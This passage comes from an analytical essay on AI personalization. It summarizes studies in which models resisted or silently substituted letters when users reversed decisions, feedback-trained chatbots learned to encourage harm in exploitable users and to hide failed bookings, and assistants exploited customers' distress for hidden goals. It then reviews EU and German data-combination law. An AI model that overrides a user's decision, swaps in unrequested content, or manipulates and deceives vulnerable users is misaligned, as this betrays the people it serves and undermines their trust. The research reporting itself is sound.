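The second study tested six models. In each run, a simulated executive spent ten rounds discussing an employee's removal with the model, then asked it for a letter reversing the position they had reached. The models wrote the letter in 197 of 270 runs. GPT-5.5 always complied, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 4 of 45 runs, usually because it first asked the executive to explain or reconsider. When Yang gave five of the models the same requests without the earlier conversation, they complied all 130 times, so the conversation had caused the resistance. Over a third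 of the letters the models did write contained changes nobody had requested, mostly apologies or softer wording.

In a second scenario, a founder decided during the conversation to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. The model carried out the decision in only 9 of 90 responses. In 36 others, it wrote an email that merely paused or delayed the plan to go public.

The third study examined what such a letter does to people. In a scripted scenario, 360 participants backed a startup with an imaginary $10,000 and wrote a letter with an AI assistant to persuade others to invest. When the lead investor later pulled out most of their money, the participants decided to withdraw and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. Its response varied at random:

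| The assistant's response | Sent a cancellation | Sent a suspension | Sent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation letter | 88% | 0% | 12% |
| Questioned the decision, citing the participant's earlier reason | 47% | 0% | 53% |
| Questioned it without citing the past | 55% | 0% | 45% |
| Asked whether to give its view first | 61% | 0% | 39% |
| Openly resisted, citing the past | 60% | 0% | 40% |
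| Wrote a letter that only suspended the investment | 12% | 75% | 13% |

When the assistant objected openly, it stopped many people from sending anything, but every letter they did send carried out their decision. Citing the participant's own past made no detectable difference. When the assistant substituted a different letter, people finished the task at the usual rate and mostly sent the wrong letter. They rated this assistant as no more eager to change their minds than one that had simply complied.

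Of the 45 people who sent the suspension letter, 34 said afterward that suspension was what they wanted. The letter may have persuaded them, or they may have been adjusting their story to fit what they had done. The other 11 still said they wanted to cancel. Many participants were unsure to begin with, since 43% of those who received the correct letter later preferred suspension.

The open objections are not manipulation by Susser and colleagues' definition, because people could see and weigh them. The substituted letter is harder to classify. Nothing marked the change, but the whole letter was on the screen, and a careful reader could have found the difference. The participants also had less reason to check because their money was imaginary.

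These experiments used history from a single conversation, so we don't yet know whether notes stored for months have the same effect. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) studies the longer run with a mathematical model. In the model, assistants that tie people more closely to their past preferences leave the population worse off, though updating the assistant's picture of each user faster offsets some of the loss. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a test that uses data from several platforms, checks for a milder version of the problem, where a system keeps recommending something the user has had enough of.

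Memory systems can adjust to a change of mind if the user states it. When the users in Bensal and colleagues' conversations admitted their mistake, sycophancy on moral questions with Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Purchase records rarely contain such statements. Someone who gives up drinking may have years of wine orders on record but no entry for the decision to stop, so an assistant that relies on those orders may keep suggesting wine.

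## Systems trained on users' reactions

A system that learns from people's reactions can change what they want next, even if nobody at the company intends it. This differs from an assistant that keeps suggesting wine because of old orders, which only repeats a person's past choices.

These systems are usually trained by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and learns to favor the actions that bring more reward. For a recommender, the reward is typically a click, a like or time spent watching. If today's recommendations affect what a person clicks next week, training can favor recommendations that make the person more likely to respond in these ways later.

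### How changing a person can pay

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, describe the problem formally. At each step $t$, the recommender has a state $s_t$, a record of its recent recommendations and the user's clicks. It makes a recommendation $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$. Training searches for a policy, a rule for choosing $a_t$ from $s_t$, that maximizes the expected total

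$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,t-1}\,r_t\right]$$

Here $T$ is the number of rounds, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The user's real preferences, $\theta_t$, do not appear in the formula, but they influence what the user clicks, and the recommendation $a_t$ can change them. A recommendation can therefore raise the total by suiting the user now or by changing the user so that later recommendations score higher, and both count equally in the formula.

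As a made-up example, suppose a video app can show a user content A or content B. Content A gets 0.5 clicks every round. Content B gets 0.3 clicks in each of the first two rounds and 0.8 in each round after that, because the user has acquired a taste for it.

| Rounds counted | Clicks from A | Clicks from B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 7.0 |

A system that considers at most three rounds shows A. One that considers more rounds shows B and changes the user. A low discount factor has a similar effect to a short horizon. If the rounds never end, the system shows B only when the discount factor $\gamma$ is above 0.63.

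The change may be good or bad for the user. B could be a chess course that is dull until the user learns the rules, or posts that make the user a little angrier every day.

### Simulated readers who become more partisan

Kasirzadeh and Evans call this kind of influence user tampering. By their definition, a recommender exploits it if it makes at least one recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. The chess course would also meet this definition, so the definition does not separate harmful influence from other influence.

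They used simulated news readers to test whether a recommender would learn to do this. In each run, the recommender made 30 recommendations to one reader, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" reader, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking either of the others. Each article from the opposing side raised a partisan reader's chance of clicking articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. The recommender used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action.

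For roughly the first quarter of the run, the recommender learned what left-wing readers liked. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked but which made them more partisan. It then showed them left-wing articles for the rest of the run. It did the reverse with right-wing readers, and gave centrists what they already liked because it could not polarize them. It used the same strategy on partisan readers it had not been trained on.

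A much simpler policy, which recommended at random for ten rounds and then stuck with whichever source had done best, was mostly harmless and earned about as many clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training repeatedly settled on the polarizing policy instead. The result also suggests that a company could avoid the harm without losing many clicks, if it knew to look for it.

The researchers built the polarizing effect into the simulated readers, basing it on studies in which exposure to opposing views made social media users more partisan. Their experiment shows that the algorithm can find and use such a weakness, but not how strong it is in real people.

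### A penalty for changing preferences

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose penalizing recommenders for the changes they cause in users' preferences. They represented simulated users' preferences as directions on a circle. Users in some regions chose more consistently, which made them easier to satisfy. Over ten rounds, a recommender that planned ahead drove users from the region where they started into one narrow region. A recommender that considered only the next choice pushed them the same way, but less strongly.

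The penalty depends on how much users would have liked the recommended items if their preferences had developed in a way the designer considers safe. Carroll and colleagues use two such baselines, the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations. The recommender then maximizes

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t\cdot u_t+\nu_1\,x_t\cdot u_0+\nu_2\,x_t\cdot u_t^{\text{rand}}\right]$$

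where $x_t$ is the item the user picks, $u_t$ the user's current preferences, $u_0$ the initial ones, $u_t^{\text{rand}}$ the ones that random recommendations would have produced, and $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ the weights on the two baselines. The product $x_t\cdot u_t$ measures how much a user with preferences $u_t$ enjoys item $x_t$. The experiments gave all three terms equal weight:

| Recommender | Judged by current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences after random recommendations |
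|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Far-sighted with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Users of the far-sighted recommender without the penalty liked what they got, but would not have liked it under their earlier preferences. The penalty largely fixed this. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, which Carroll and colleagues describe as a slight loss, but it is a drop of about 30%, which few companies would accept voluntarily. The penalty also improved the short-sighted recommender's results on all three measures, but Carroll and colleagues call that recommender's behavior somewhat arbitrary, so the improvement may not carry over to other settings.

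The choice of baseline is the hardest part, as the earlier example shows. Suppose the penalty uses only initial preferences, with a weight of 1. Content A scores 5.0 for clicks and 5.0 for the clicks the user would have made with their original tastes. Content B scores 7.0 and 3.0. They tie at 10.0, and any larger weight makes the system show A. Now suppose the baseline is random recommendations, under which the user would have come across B anyway and liked it from the fifth round on. B's second score rises to 6.0, so the system shows B, with a total of 13.0 to A's 10.0.

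Neither baseline is neutral. Using initial preferences as the baseline counts against the chess course and against anyone who has changed their mind for good reasons. Random recommendations reflect the platform's content, so on a site full of gossip, a growing taste for gossip would look natural. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare users with people who could see all the content and decide freely how their tastes should develop, but nobody can collect data on such people.

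A real platform would also have to estimate preferences it can't observe. In one test, a model trained on users' past choices estimated the unpenalized far-sighted recommender's combined score at 7.17, more than double the true score of 3.36. Its estimate for the penalized version was 15.15, close to the true 15.52. The model ranked the two correctly, but its largest error was on the recommender that the measure is meant to detect.

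### Trained adversaries against real people

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) reports experiments on real people. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate how people play simple games, used reinforcement learning to train an "adversary" against the imitation, and then had the adversary play against volunteers. They gave each adversary an explicit goal, so the experiments test whether such a system can steer people, not whether it would do so without being given that goal.

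In the first game, 157 people repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices paid one cent. The adversary's goal was to make them favor one square, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square. People still chose the target 70% of the time. The adversary assigned most of the other square's rewards to moments when people were unlikely to choose it, so they seldom received those rewards.

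In the second game, people had to press a key for a common shape and hold back for a rare one. The adversary raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7 by changing only the order of the shapes. In the third game, people invested money with the adversary, which repaid them generously at first and then kept more. When the researchers changed the adversary's goal to an equal split, the same method produced fairer outcomes.

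Dezfouli and colleagues also provide some evidence that better prediction makes steering more effective. Against simulated human players, the adversary trained on human choices got its target chosen 76% of the time. An adversary trained on a standard learning algorithm got 58%, because people don't choose the way that algorithm does. The knowledge that helped was mostly about people in general. The first and third adversaries also used each player's earlier moves and the second did not, but they played different games, so the results don't show how much the personal history added.

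### Language models trained for good ratings

A chatbot can learn from ratings as a recommender learns from clicks. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. The model talked with simulated users, played by other language models, who rated its answers from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs-down, trained the model to produce more conversations like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated, and repeated the process.

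| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip or table | No mention of a failed booking | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | The good mood of users who went ahead | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

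These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training. They also appeared in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, which suggests they weren't specific to Llama.

At first, all the simulated users were exploitable, meaning they could give harmful answers good ratings. That is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would want to hear a hard truth. So the researchers made only some of the therapy users exploitable and gave the model a background note on each user. The notes described exploitable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to give them harmful answers while treating everyone else properly.

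A note that calls someone gullible almost gives the answer away, so Williams and colleagues tried other clues, with half of the users exploitable:

| What set exploitable users apart | Result |
|---|---|
| Clear hints in their messages, no note | Learned faster than with the original notes |
| Faint hints in their messages, no note | Struggled with one turn of conversation, succeeded with two |
| Nothing at the start | Harmful in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% with others |
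| A favorite color of red instead of blue | Learned faster than with the original notes |

The color result matters most for profiling. A model can use any recorded fact that correlates with giving good ratings to bad answers, even if the fact itself reveals no weakness and the model has no theory of why some people are weak.

The remedies only partly worked. Even when safety examples made up three-quarters of the training data, they barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting. They did improve the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, which could give a developer false confidence. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the model learned a subtler trick. It asked whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather, instead of lying about the failed booking.

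When only 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model scored the same as the original on the standard tests. A test that averages over ordinary questions will usually miss harm that depends on who is asking. Reading the model's private reasoning was no more useful for detecting the harm, because the model nearly always justified its harmful answers there as good for the user.

Unlike the far-sighted recommenders, these models did not need to plan ahead or change anyone's preferences. Most of the harm arose in conversations of one or two turns. Training on conversations of up to ten turns made little difference, apparently because the method became unstable.

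The study's main weakness is its simulated users. In the simulations, the booking tool always failed, and users who followed risky advice always enjoyed the result. Williams and colleagues reply that their argument depends only on a small minority of real people rewarding bad answers, which is plausible. No one knows how many people do so, or how clearly their records would set them apart.

### Hearts for Meta's chatbot

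Meta has trained a chatbot on the reactions of real users. In Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, the reward was the heart emoji that people can attach to an answer from Meta AI, which they do about once in a thousand messages. The researchers trained one model to predict hearts, then used its predictions to train the chatbot, along with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned users to one of three versions:

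| | No weight on hearts | Moderate weight | Heavy weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The last row shows an unintended strategy. People often send a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly to a user who had not finished. It also became more cheerful. Even the 28% increase means only about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The smaller increase is less certain than it looks, because the researchers assigned users at random but calculated the margin of error as if every message came from a different person.

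This trial confirms that real reactions can teach a chatbot habits nobody asked for, though saying "bye" too often is much less harmful than encouraging theft. The safety reward may have prevented worse behavior, since Han and colleagues found that gains in hearts tended to come with losses in safety. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where some users may be lonely or upset. The paper doesn't report whether the chatbot treated those users differently from others, so it doesn't test Williams and colleagues' most troubling finding.

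El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, report that misalignment emerges when language models compete for audiences. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that when a model is trained on user feedback, a small amount of malicious feedback can make it repeat false information to everyone.

### Whether a broader profile would expose more people

Current assistants can exploit a user's known weakness without special training. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models the role of a company's chat assistant and a hidden goal that conflicted with the model's own advice. One customer, choosing between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher, said that money was extremely tight. The assistant, which had been told to promote the voucher, cited her tight budget as a reason to take it.

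Twelve of the 15 models used customers' distress or money problems in this way. Among the nine open models, when customers said money was tight, the share of replies that exploited their situation rose by 10.4 percentage points more than when they said money was no issue. The gap grew to 15.8 percentage points when the instructions promised the model 100 points for success and told it to consider what the customer wanted and feared. One of the other three models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, almost never pushed the hidden goal, so the behavior is avoidable. Jiang and colleagues measured what the assistants wrote, not whether customers would follow the advice.

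In that experiment, the customer had to disclose the problem, but a payment app could infer it from her balance. Such inferences are the main reason to expect a cross-domain profile to make exploitation easier, and the A and B example shows how the effect could be sudden. Suppose only 2% of users acquire the taste for B, while the rest keep clicking it at a rate of 0.3. Over ten rounds, showing B to everyone earns 3.1 clicks per person, compared with 5.0 for A, so a system that can't tell users apart shows everyone A. B earns more clicks only if the system can find a group in which more than half of the people are susceptible.

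Suppose a sign in the payment records is ten times as common among susceptible users as among others, and so is a sign in the food orders:

| Users selected by | Share susceptible | Clicks per person from B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 3.1 |
| One sign | 17% | 3.7 |
| Both signs | 67% | 5.7 |

The two sources are complements because neither alone changes what the system does, but both together do. This assumes the two signs are independent. If both merely reflect a low income, the second adds little, and the system keeps showing A. A system that can switch back to A if B fails would also need less certainty, and so less data, before trying B.

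None of these experiments varied how many areas of life the data came from. Williams and colleagues changed the kind of clue, Jiang and colleagues changed one sentence, and Dezfouli and colleagues used moves within a single game. The closest result again suggests that conversation can substitute for a profile, because a model that started with no information about its users could still partly tell them apart after a brief exchange. Researchers could measure the effect of breadth by repeating Williams and colleagues' training with simulated users based on real records, giving the model one service's data in some runs and combined data from several services in others.

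### How far ahead deployed recommenders look

Companies use reinforcement learning on a large scale. Carroll and colleagues describe long-term engagement as a growing aim and cite work by YouTube and Meta. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommender at the Chinese video company Kuaishou that learns from users' reactions. In live tests, this training increased watch time by 0.61% and time in the app by 0.30%. Those gains are worth a lot to a large platform, but they don't show whether the recommender changed users' tastes or merely matched them better.

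There are reasons to doubt that today's systems plan far ahead. A person's decision to come back next month depends on thousands of recommendations and much else in their life, so it's hard to tell how much any one recommendation contributed. Han and colleagues say that signals such as whether users return can be much harder to model than hearts, and they left training on such signals to future work. The A and B example is far easier because the change takes only two rounds and always works.

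A short horizon offers only limited protection, however. The short-horizon recommender in Carroll and colleagues' simulation still shifted its users' preferences, and a system that times loan offers can manipulate users by optimizing only for the next acceptance. Companies can also select for longer-term effects through their own testing. If a company runs several versions of a short-horizon recommender for three months and keeps the one whose users return most often, it may choose the version that changed its users most, without anyone checking how they changed.

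## Limits on combining data: the German Facebook case and the Digital Markets Act

Since 2019, European regulators have restricted companies from combining personal data, on the principle that people should be able to refuse it. They did so without waiting for experiments on whether a broader profile makes people easier to steer. Neither the German case against Facebook nor the Digital Markets Act, the EU law that followed, requires proof that combined data predict behavior better or that anyone used them to manipulate people.

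### The German case against Facebook

In February 2019 the Bundeskartellamt (2019), Germany's competition authority, banned Facebook from combining people's data from different sources without their consent. Until then, anyone who wanted an account had to let Facebook add data from its other services, such as Instagram and WhatsApp, and from other companies' websites and apps. A site with a "Like" button sent data to Facebook as soon as a visitor opened the page, even if they never clicked the button. Sites that used Facebook's analytics software also sent it data, with no visible sign to visitors. The authority did not object to the data Facebook collected on its own site, because people know that a social network does this.

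Privacy complaints usually go to data protection authorities, but the Bundeskartellamt treated this one as an abuse of market power. Facebook had more than 95% of Germany's daily social network users, so people who disliked its terms had no comparable network to switch to. The authority did not count YouTube, Snapchat or Twitter as rivals, since each offered only part of what a social network does. Under German case law, a dominant company can exploit its customers through unfair contract terms as well as through high prices. The authority judged Facebook's terms against the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and concluded that ticking a box to accept them was not voluntary consent.

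The authority also argued that combining the data had helped Facebook gain market power, because detailed profiles make ad space more valuable and competitors could not build them. This argument is about competition, and the announcement does not compare what Facebook could predict with and without the outside data.

The authority's president called the remedy an "internal divestiture". Facebook would keep Instagram and WhatsApp, but each service's data would have to stay with that service unless the user agreed to combine it. Facebook appealed, and a court in Düsseldorf suspended the ban in August 2019. Germany's Federal Court of Justice reversed the suspension in June 2020. Its main objection was that Facebook gave people no choice between a service personalized with data from all over the internet and one personalized only with their activity on Facebook. In 2021 the Düsseldorf court referred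 the data protection questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

### The 2023 ruling and what Meta changed

The Court of Justice ruled in case C-252/21 in July 2023, by which time Facebook's parent company had renamed itself Meta. According to the court's press release, *A national competition authority can find, in the context of the examination* (2023), a competition authority may find a breach of the GDPR when it needs to do so to establish an abuse, as long as it cooperates with the privacy regulators.

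The Court then considered Meta's possible reasons for combining data. The GDPR lets a company process personal data without consent if a contract with the user requires it, but the Court held that the processing must be objectively indispensable to that contract. For example, a courier needs an address to deliver a parcel, but a social network can show people their friends' photos without knowing which shoes they looked at on other sites. The Court doubted that personalized content would pass this test. A company can also rely on a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the user's rights, but the Court held that personalized advertising does not justify this kind of processing without consent.

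The ruling is stricter about sensitive subjects, such as politics, religion and sexual orientation. If someone visits a political party's website and Meta links the visit to their account in a way that reveals their opinions, Meta is processing sensitive data, which the GDPR prohibits with only a few exceptions. Visiting such a site does not count as making the information public, according to the text reprinted in FRA's *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023).

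Consent remained as a possible legal basis. The Court said that users of a dominant network can still give valid consent, but that dominance is an important reason to doubt whether they gave it freely, and the company must prove that they did. People who refuse must be able to keep using the service. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2023) requires the company to offer them an equivalent alternative without the extra processing, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". Meta later based its business model in Europe on that phrase.

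The German case ended in October 2024, when Meta withdrew its appeal. The Bundeskartellamt's *Facebook proceeding concluded* (2024) lists what Meta had changed or agreed to change. A new Accounts Center lets people decide whether to connect services such as Facebook and Instagram, and cookie settings let them keep data from other websites and apps separate. People who refuse can still use their Facebook login on other sites, whereas previously they had to accept all the tracking to do so. Meta also agreed to notify users who had previously agreed to have their data combined. It may still combine everyone's data for security purposes, but only for a fixed period.

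The authority closed the case at its own discretion and did not find that Meta now complied with the law. It said other regulators had better tools to go further.

### Schrems and the limits of consent

Six days earlier, the Court of Justice had ruled in C-446/21, another case about combined data. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had received Facebook ads aimed at gay people, although his profile did not mention his sexual orientation. He had mentioned it at a public panel discussion.

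The Court held that a social network may not combine and analyze all the personal data it has obtained, on and off its platform, for targeted advertising without a time limit and without distinguishing between types of data. This follows from the GDPR's principle of data minimization, which limits processing to what the purpose requires. The Court also held that Schrems's public statement about his sexual orientation did not entitle Meta to use other data about it from outside websites and apps.

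Data minimization applies even when users have given valid consent, so a company still can't keep all their data indefinitely for advertising. But the Court didn't specify how long data may be kept or which data is permitted, so national courts and regulators have to set the limits case by case. BEUC's *Users still stuck in the mud* (2026), an analysis by Europe's main federation of consumer groups, argues that Meta's tracking remains excessive even for people who chose less personalized ads.

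### What Article 5(2) requires

The German case took more than five years and applied to one company. The EU's Digital Markets Act turns the same idea into a standing rule for the largest platforms, which have had to follow it since March 2024.

The Act applies to "gatekeepers". The Commission, the EU's executive, presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has either at least €7.5 billion in annual EU revenue or a market value of at least €75 billion, and also runs a "core platform service" with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The Act lists ten kinds of core platform service, including search engines, social networks, messaging, operating systems, advertising services and virtual assistants. The Commission then designates specific services. By May 2024 it had named seven gatekeepers: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft.

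Article 5(2) prohibits a gatekeeper from doing four things unless the user has had a specific choice and has consented:

- using data from other companies' websites and apps that rely on its core platform services to sell advertising
- combining data from a core platform service with data from any of its other services or from another company
- using data from a core platform service in a separate service, or the reverse
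- signing people in to its other services in order to combine their data

The gatekeeper can't rely on a contract or a legitimate interest in place of consent, though it may still process data to meet a legal obligation or protect someone's life. If a user refuses consent, the gatekeeper may ask again for the same purpose only once a year.

A user who refuses to have their data combined must get a less personalized but equivalent alternative. Its quality may be lower only as a direct result of not having the data. In October 2025 the Commission and the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, published draft guidelines on how the Act and the GDPR apply together. Under the guidelines, as quoted by BEUC, the alternative "should not differ, in terms of performance, experience and conditions of access".

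A company can't avoid the rule by putting several services inside one app. The Commission counts Messenger, Facebook Dating and Facebook's games as separate from Facebook itself. In its compliance report for 2026, Meta (2026) describes the following choices:

| Service | What a user who refuses gets |
|---|---|
| Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp | Separate accounts, without features such as cross-posting |
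| Ads on Facebook and Instagram | A paid version without ads, or less personalized ads |
| Messenger | A new account without old conversations, but with an optional one-time import of contacts |
| Facebook games | Single-player games only |
| Facebook Dating | No access |

### The dispute over "consent or pay"

In November 2023, Meta began asking Europeans to either accept personalized ads or pay for a version without ads. The subscription now costs €5.99 a month on a computer and €7.99 in a phone app, plus a charge for each additional account.

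In April 2025 the Commission found that this choice broke the Act and fined Meta €200 million (*Commission finds Apple and Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act*, 2025). Meta had offered no otherwise equivalent version that used less personal data. The decision gave the company 60 days to comply, according to a Commission paper for its expert group. The paper also mentions the imbalance of power between Meta and its users.

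Meta has appealed, and argues in *Why the Commission's Decision Undermines the Goals of the DMA* (2025) that the Court of Justice had already approved a choice between a subscription and free use with personalized ads. The Court accepted in principle that a company may charge a fee, but only "if necessary", and it left the company to prove that people had consented freely. It was also interpreting the GDPR, not the Digital Markets Act. The Act separately requires a less personalized equivalent, and a service that costs €72 a year is not available on the same conditions as a free one. The Commission has the better reading of the Act, though the EU courts will make the final decision.

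In November 2024, Meta had added a free option with less personalized ads, some of which users could not skip for a few seconds (Fortune, 2024). The 2025 decision did not cover this version. After further talks, Meta introduced new screens in January 2026 that require everyone who opts for ads to choose between personalized and less personalized ones. The Commission had welcomed this change as an "effective choice" in *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025).

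BEUC, which has campaigned against Meta's model since 2023, disagrees. The first screen still offers only a subscription or ads, so some people will pay without learning that a free option with less tracking exists. The choice between the two kinds of ads comes on a later screen, which describes personalized ads more favorably. BEUC thinks that screen probably preselects them for people who never changed the earlier default. BEUC also objects to the ad breaks, and its argument here is strong because a company doesn't have to interrupt people just because it has less data. Meta may earn less from less relevant ads and want to make up the difference, but the Act excuses only a loss of quality that the missing data directly causes.

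A Commission spokesperson told The Current that the case was still open after the new screens were announced and that the Commission planned to monitor how many people chose each option. In June 2026 an EU court partly sided with Meta in another dispute involving the Act, according to Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (2026). The draft guidelines drew more than 100 responses, and The Brussels Times' *EU evaluates public feedback on merging digital markets, GDPR enforcement* reports that the final version was due in the last quarter of 2026. The Commission's *Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks* (2026), a study published in October, calls the improvements in advertising transparency under the Act piecemeal and finds gaps in users' control.

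### An assistant with mail, maps and payments

Suppose a woman in Paris asks Gemini to order dinner near her meeting, and it can draw on her email, calendar, map history and payments. Whether Article 5(2) applies depends on which of Google's services the records come from. In 2023 the Commission designated Google's search engine, Maps, YouTube, Android, Chrome, app store, shopping service and advertising service, but decided not to designate Gmail. None of the designations from 2023 and 2024 was for a virtual assistant. On that list, the rule would work out roughly as follows:

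| What Google does | Is consent required under Article 5(2)? |
|---|---|
| Combines her Maps history with her Gmail | Yes, because Maps is a core platform service |
| Combines her payment records with her searches | Yes, because the search engine is one |
| Combines her Gmail with her calendar | Probably not, because neither is one |
| Uses her Gmail to choose ads | Yes, because the advertising service is one |
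| Uses only what she types in the chat | Probably not, because nothing is combined |

The GDPR partly fills the gaps. Reading the time and place of the meeting is arguably indispensable to ordering the dinner she asked for, but keeping a note that she eats late when stressed is not, so Google would need another legal basis for keeping it.

Article 5(2) does not apply to an assistant from a company that is not a gatekeeper, even if the user connects it to the same accounts. The Act also makes such connections easier by requiring gatekeepers to let people transfer their data continuously to services they choose. It is meant to stop the largest companies from using one service to strengthen another, so it does not prohibit a cross-domain profile that the user assembles elsewhere.

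The rule restricts combining data across services, but a single service can collect data about many areas of life. A payment company can build a broad profile from its own records alone, as Alipay's bills show. Payment apps are also not among the ten kinds of service the Act covers.

Once the woman consents, Article 5(2) does not limit how the assistant uses the profile to steer her, though other rules do, including the EU's bans on manipulation.

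### WhatsApp in India

India reached a similar result through ordinary competition law. In 2016 WhatsApp gave existing users a chance to opt out of sharing their data with the rest of Meta for advertising. In 2021 it told users to accept wider sharing or stop using the app. The Competition Commission of India ruled in November 2024 that this demand was an abuse of dominance. It fined Meta 2.13 billion rupees (about $25 million) and banned WhatsApp from sharing user data with other Meta companies for advertising for five years.

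The ban was stricter than anything in the German case because it applied even to people who were willing to share their data. An appeal tribunal removed it in November 2025 but upheld the fine. It reasoned that a ban is unnecessary if people can decide for themselves, and later clarified that their right to refuse also covers advertising. The dispute then moved to India's Supreme Court. So far, India's remedy is close to the German one, with data combination allowed for users who agree to it.

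### How many people refuse

Neither the Commission's announcement nor BEUC's analysis gives a figure for how many Meta users have chosen less personalized ads. BEUC thinks the vast majority never reached that choice under the 2024 design, because Meta told them on an earlier screen that they were "all set."

Suppose, for example, that 600 of 1,000 people would choose less personalized ads if they saw both options. If 900 of the 1,000 stop at the earlier screen, only 100 see the choice, and about 60 of those choose less personalized ads. The company could truthfully report that about 6% of its users had chosen less personalized ads, even though 60% would have done so if they had seen the choice.

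The closest large-scale evidence comes from iPhones. Since 2021, Apple has required apps to ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, with two equally prominent buttons. Flurry, an analytics company, estimated a year later that about a quarter of users worldwide agreed. That suggests most people refuse when refusing is free and takes one tap. But the wording of Apple's prompt may lower consent, because it uses the word "track" and doesn't mention any benefit, while Meta's wording may raise it.

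Experiments confirm that the design of cookie notices strongly affects whether people consent. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens and colleagues found, in an experiment with only 40 participants, that removing the "reject" button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. In *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Utz and colleagues tested notices on more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. They estimated that fewer than 0.1% of visitors would agree to third-party cookies if notices left every option off by default and asked about each purpose separately.

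A consent rate therefore depends on the design of the consent screen as well as on people's wishes. Many people just want the notice to go away, so a very low rate doesn't prove that nearly everyone objects, nor does a high rate prove that people want their data combined.

### Objections and replies

One objection to these limits is that people lose features they value. Facebook Dating promises to hide users from their Facebook friends, which requires knowing who those friends are, so Meta closes it to anyone who refuses to let it combine their data. The missing data does reduce quality here, but the feature needs only a list of friends, and Meta could ask for consent to use that alone. Such losses can also be reduced. People who separated Messenger from Facebook at first had to start without their contacts, until Meta added a one-time import after discussions with the Commission.

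Advertisers, especially small ones, could also lose customers. Wernerfelt and colleagues' experiment on Meta found such a loss when ads were targeted without purchase reports. Small traders can also be affected as users, because Meta warns people who choose less personalized ads that their ability to advertise will be limited. But Meta chose to impose this restriction, and BEUC cites it as a reason to doubt that the less personalized option is equivalent.

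The cost to Meta is unclear. Meta (2025) warned investors that further changes to its less personalized ads could significantly reduce its European revenue. In the second quarter of 2026, after the new screens had appeared, Meta (2026) reported that worldwide revenue had risen 28% from a year earlier, but growth elsewhere could hide a loss in Europe. Barczentewicz, in *How will the EU DMA "pay or consent" decision impact Meta's business?*, criticizes the Commission for saying it is willing to ignore such costs when it enforces the Act. The Commission's position is easier to defend if the choice is seen as a right, because a right that applied only when it cost companies little would protect very few people.

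The third complaint is consent fatigue. Meta's users can face separate choices about linked accounts, ads, Messenger, games, dating, cookies and data from advertising partners. Few people will study seven screens, and someone who taps "agree" just to get back to their messages has hardly made a decision. The yearly limit on repeated requests helps only people who have already refused. Putting all the advertising options on one screen, as BEUC wants, would remove a step. Regulators could also rely less on consent by using the Schrems ruling to set fixed limits on how long companies may keep data for advertising and which kinds they may combine. Those limits would protect people who never read the screens.

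## Limits on manipulation and profiling in EU and Chinese law

Once someone has agreed to have their data combined, consent rules do little to limit how a company uses the resulting profile to influence them. Other EU and Chinese laws regulate the influence itself, by banning particular ways of influencing people or by requiring companies to let people turn personalization off.

### The AI Act's two bans on manipulation

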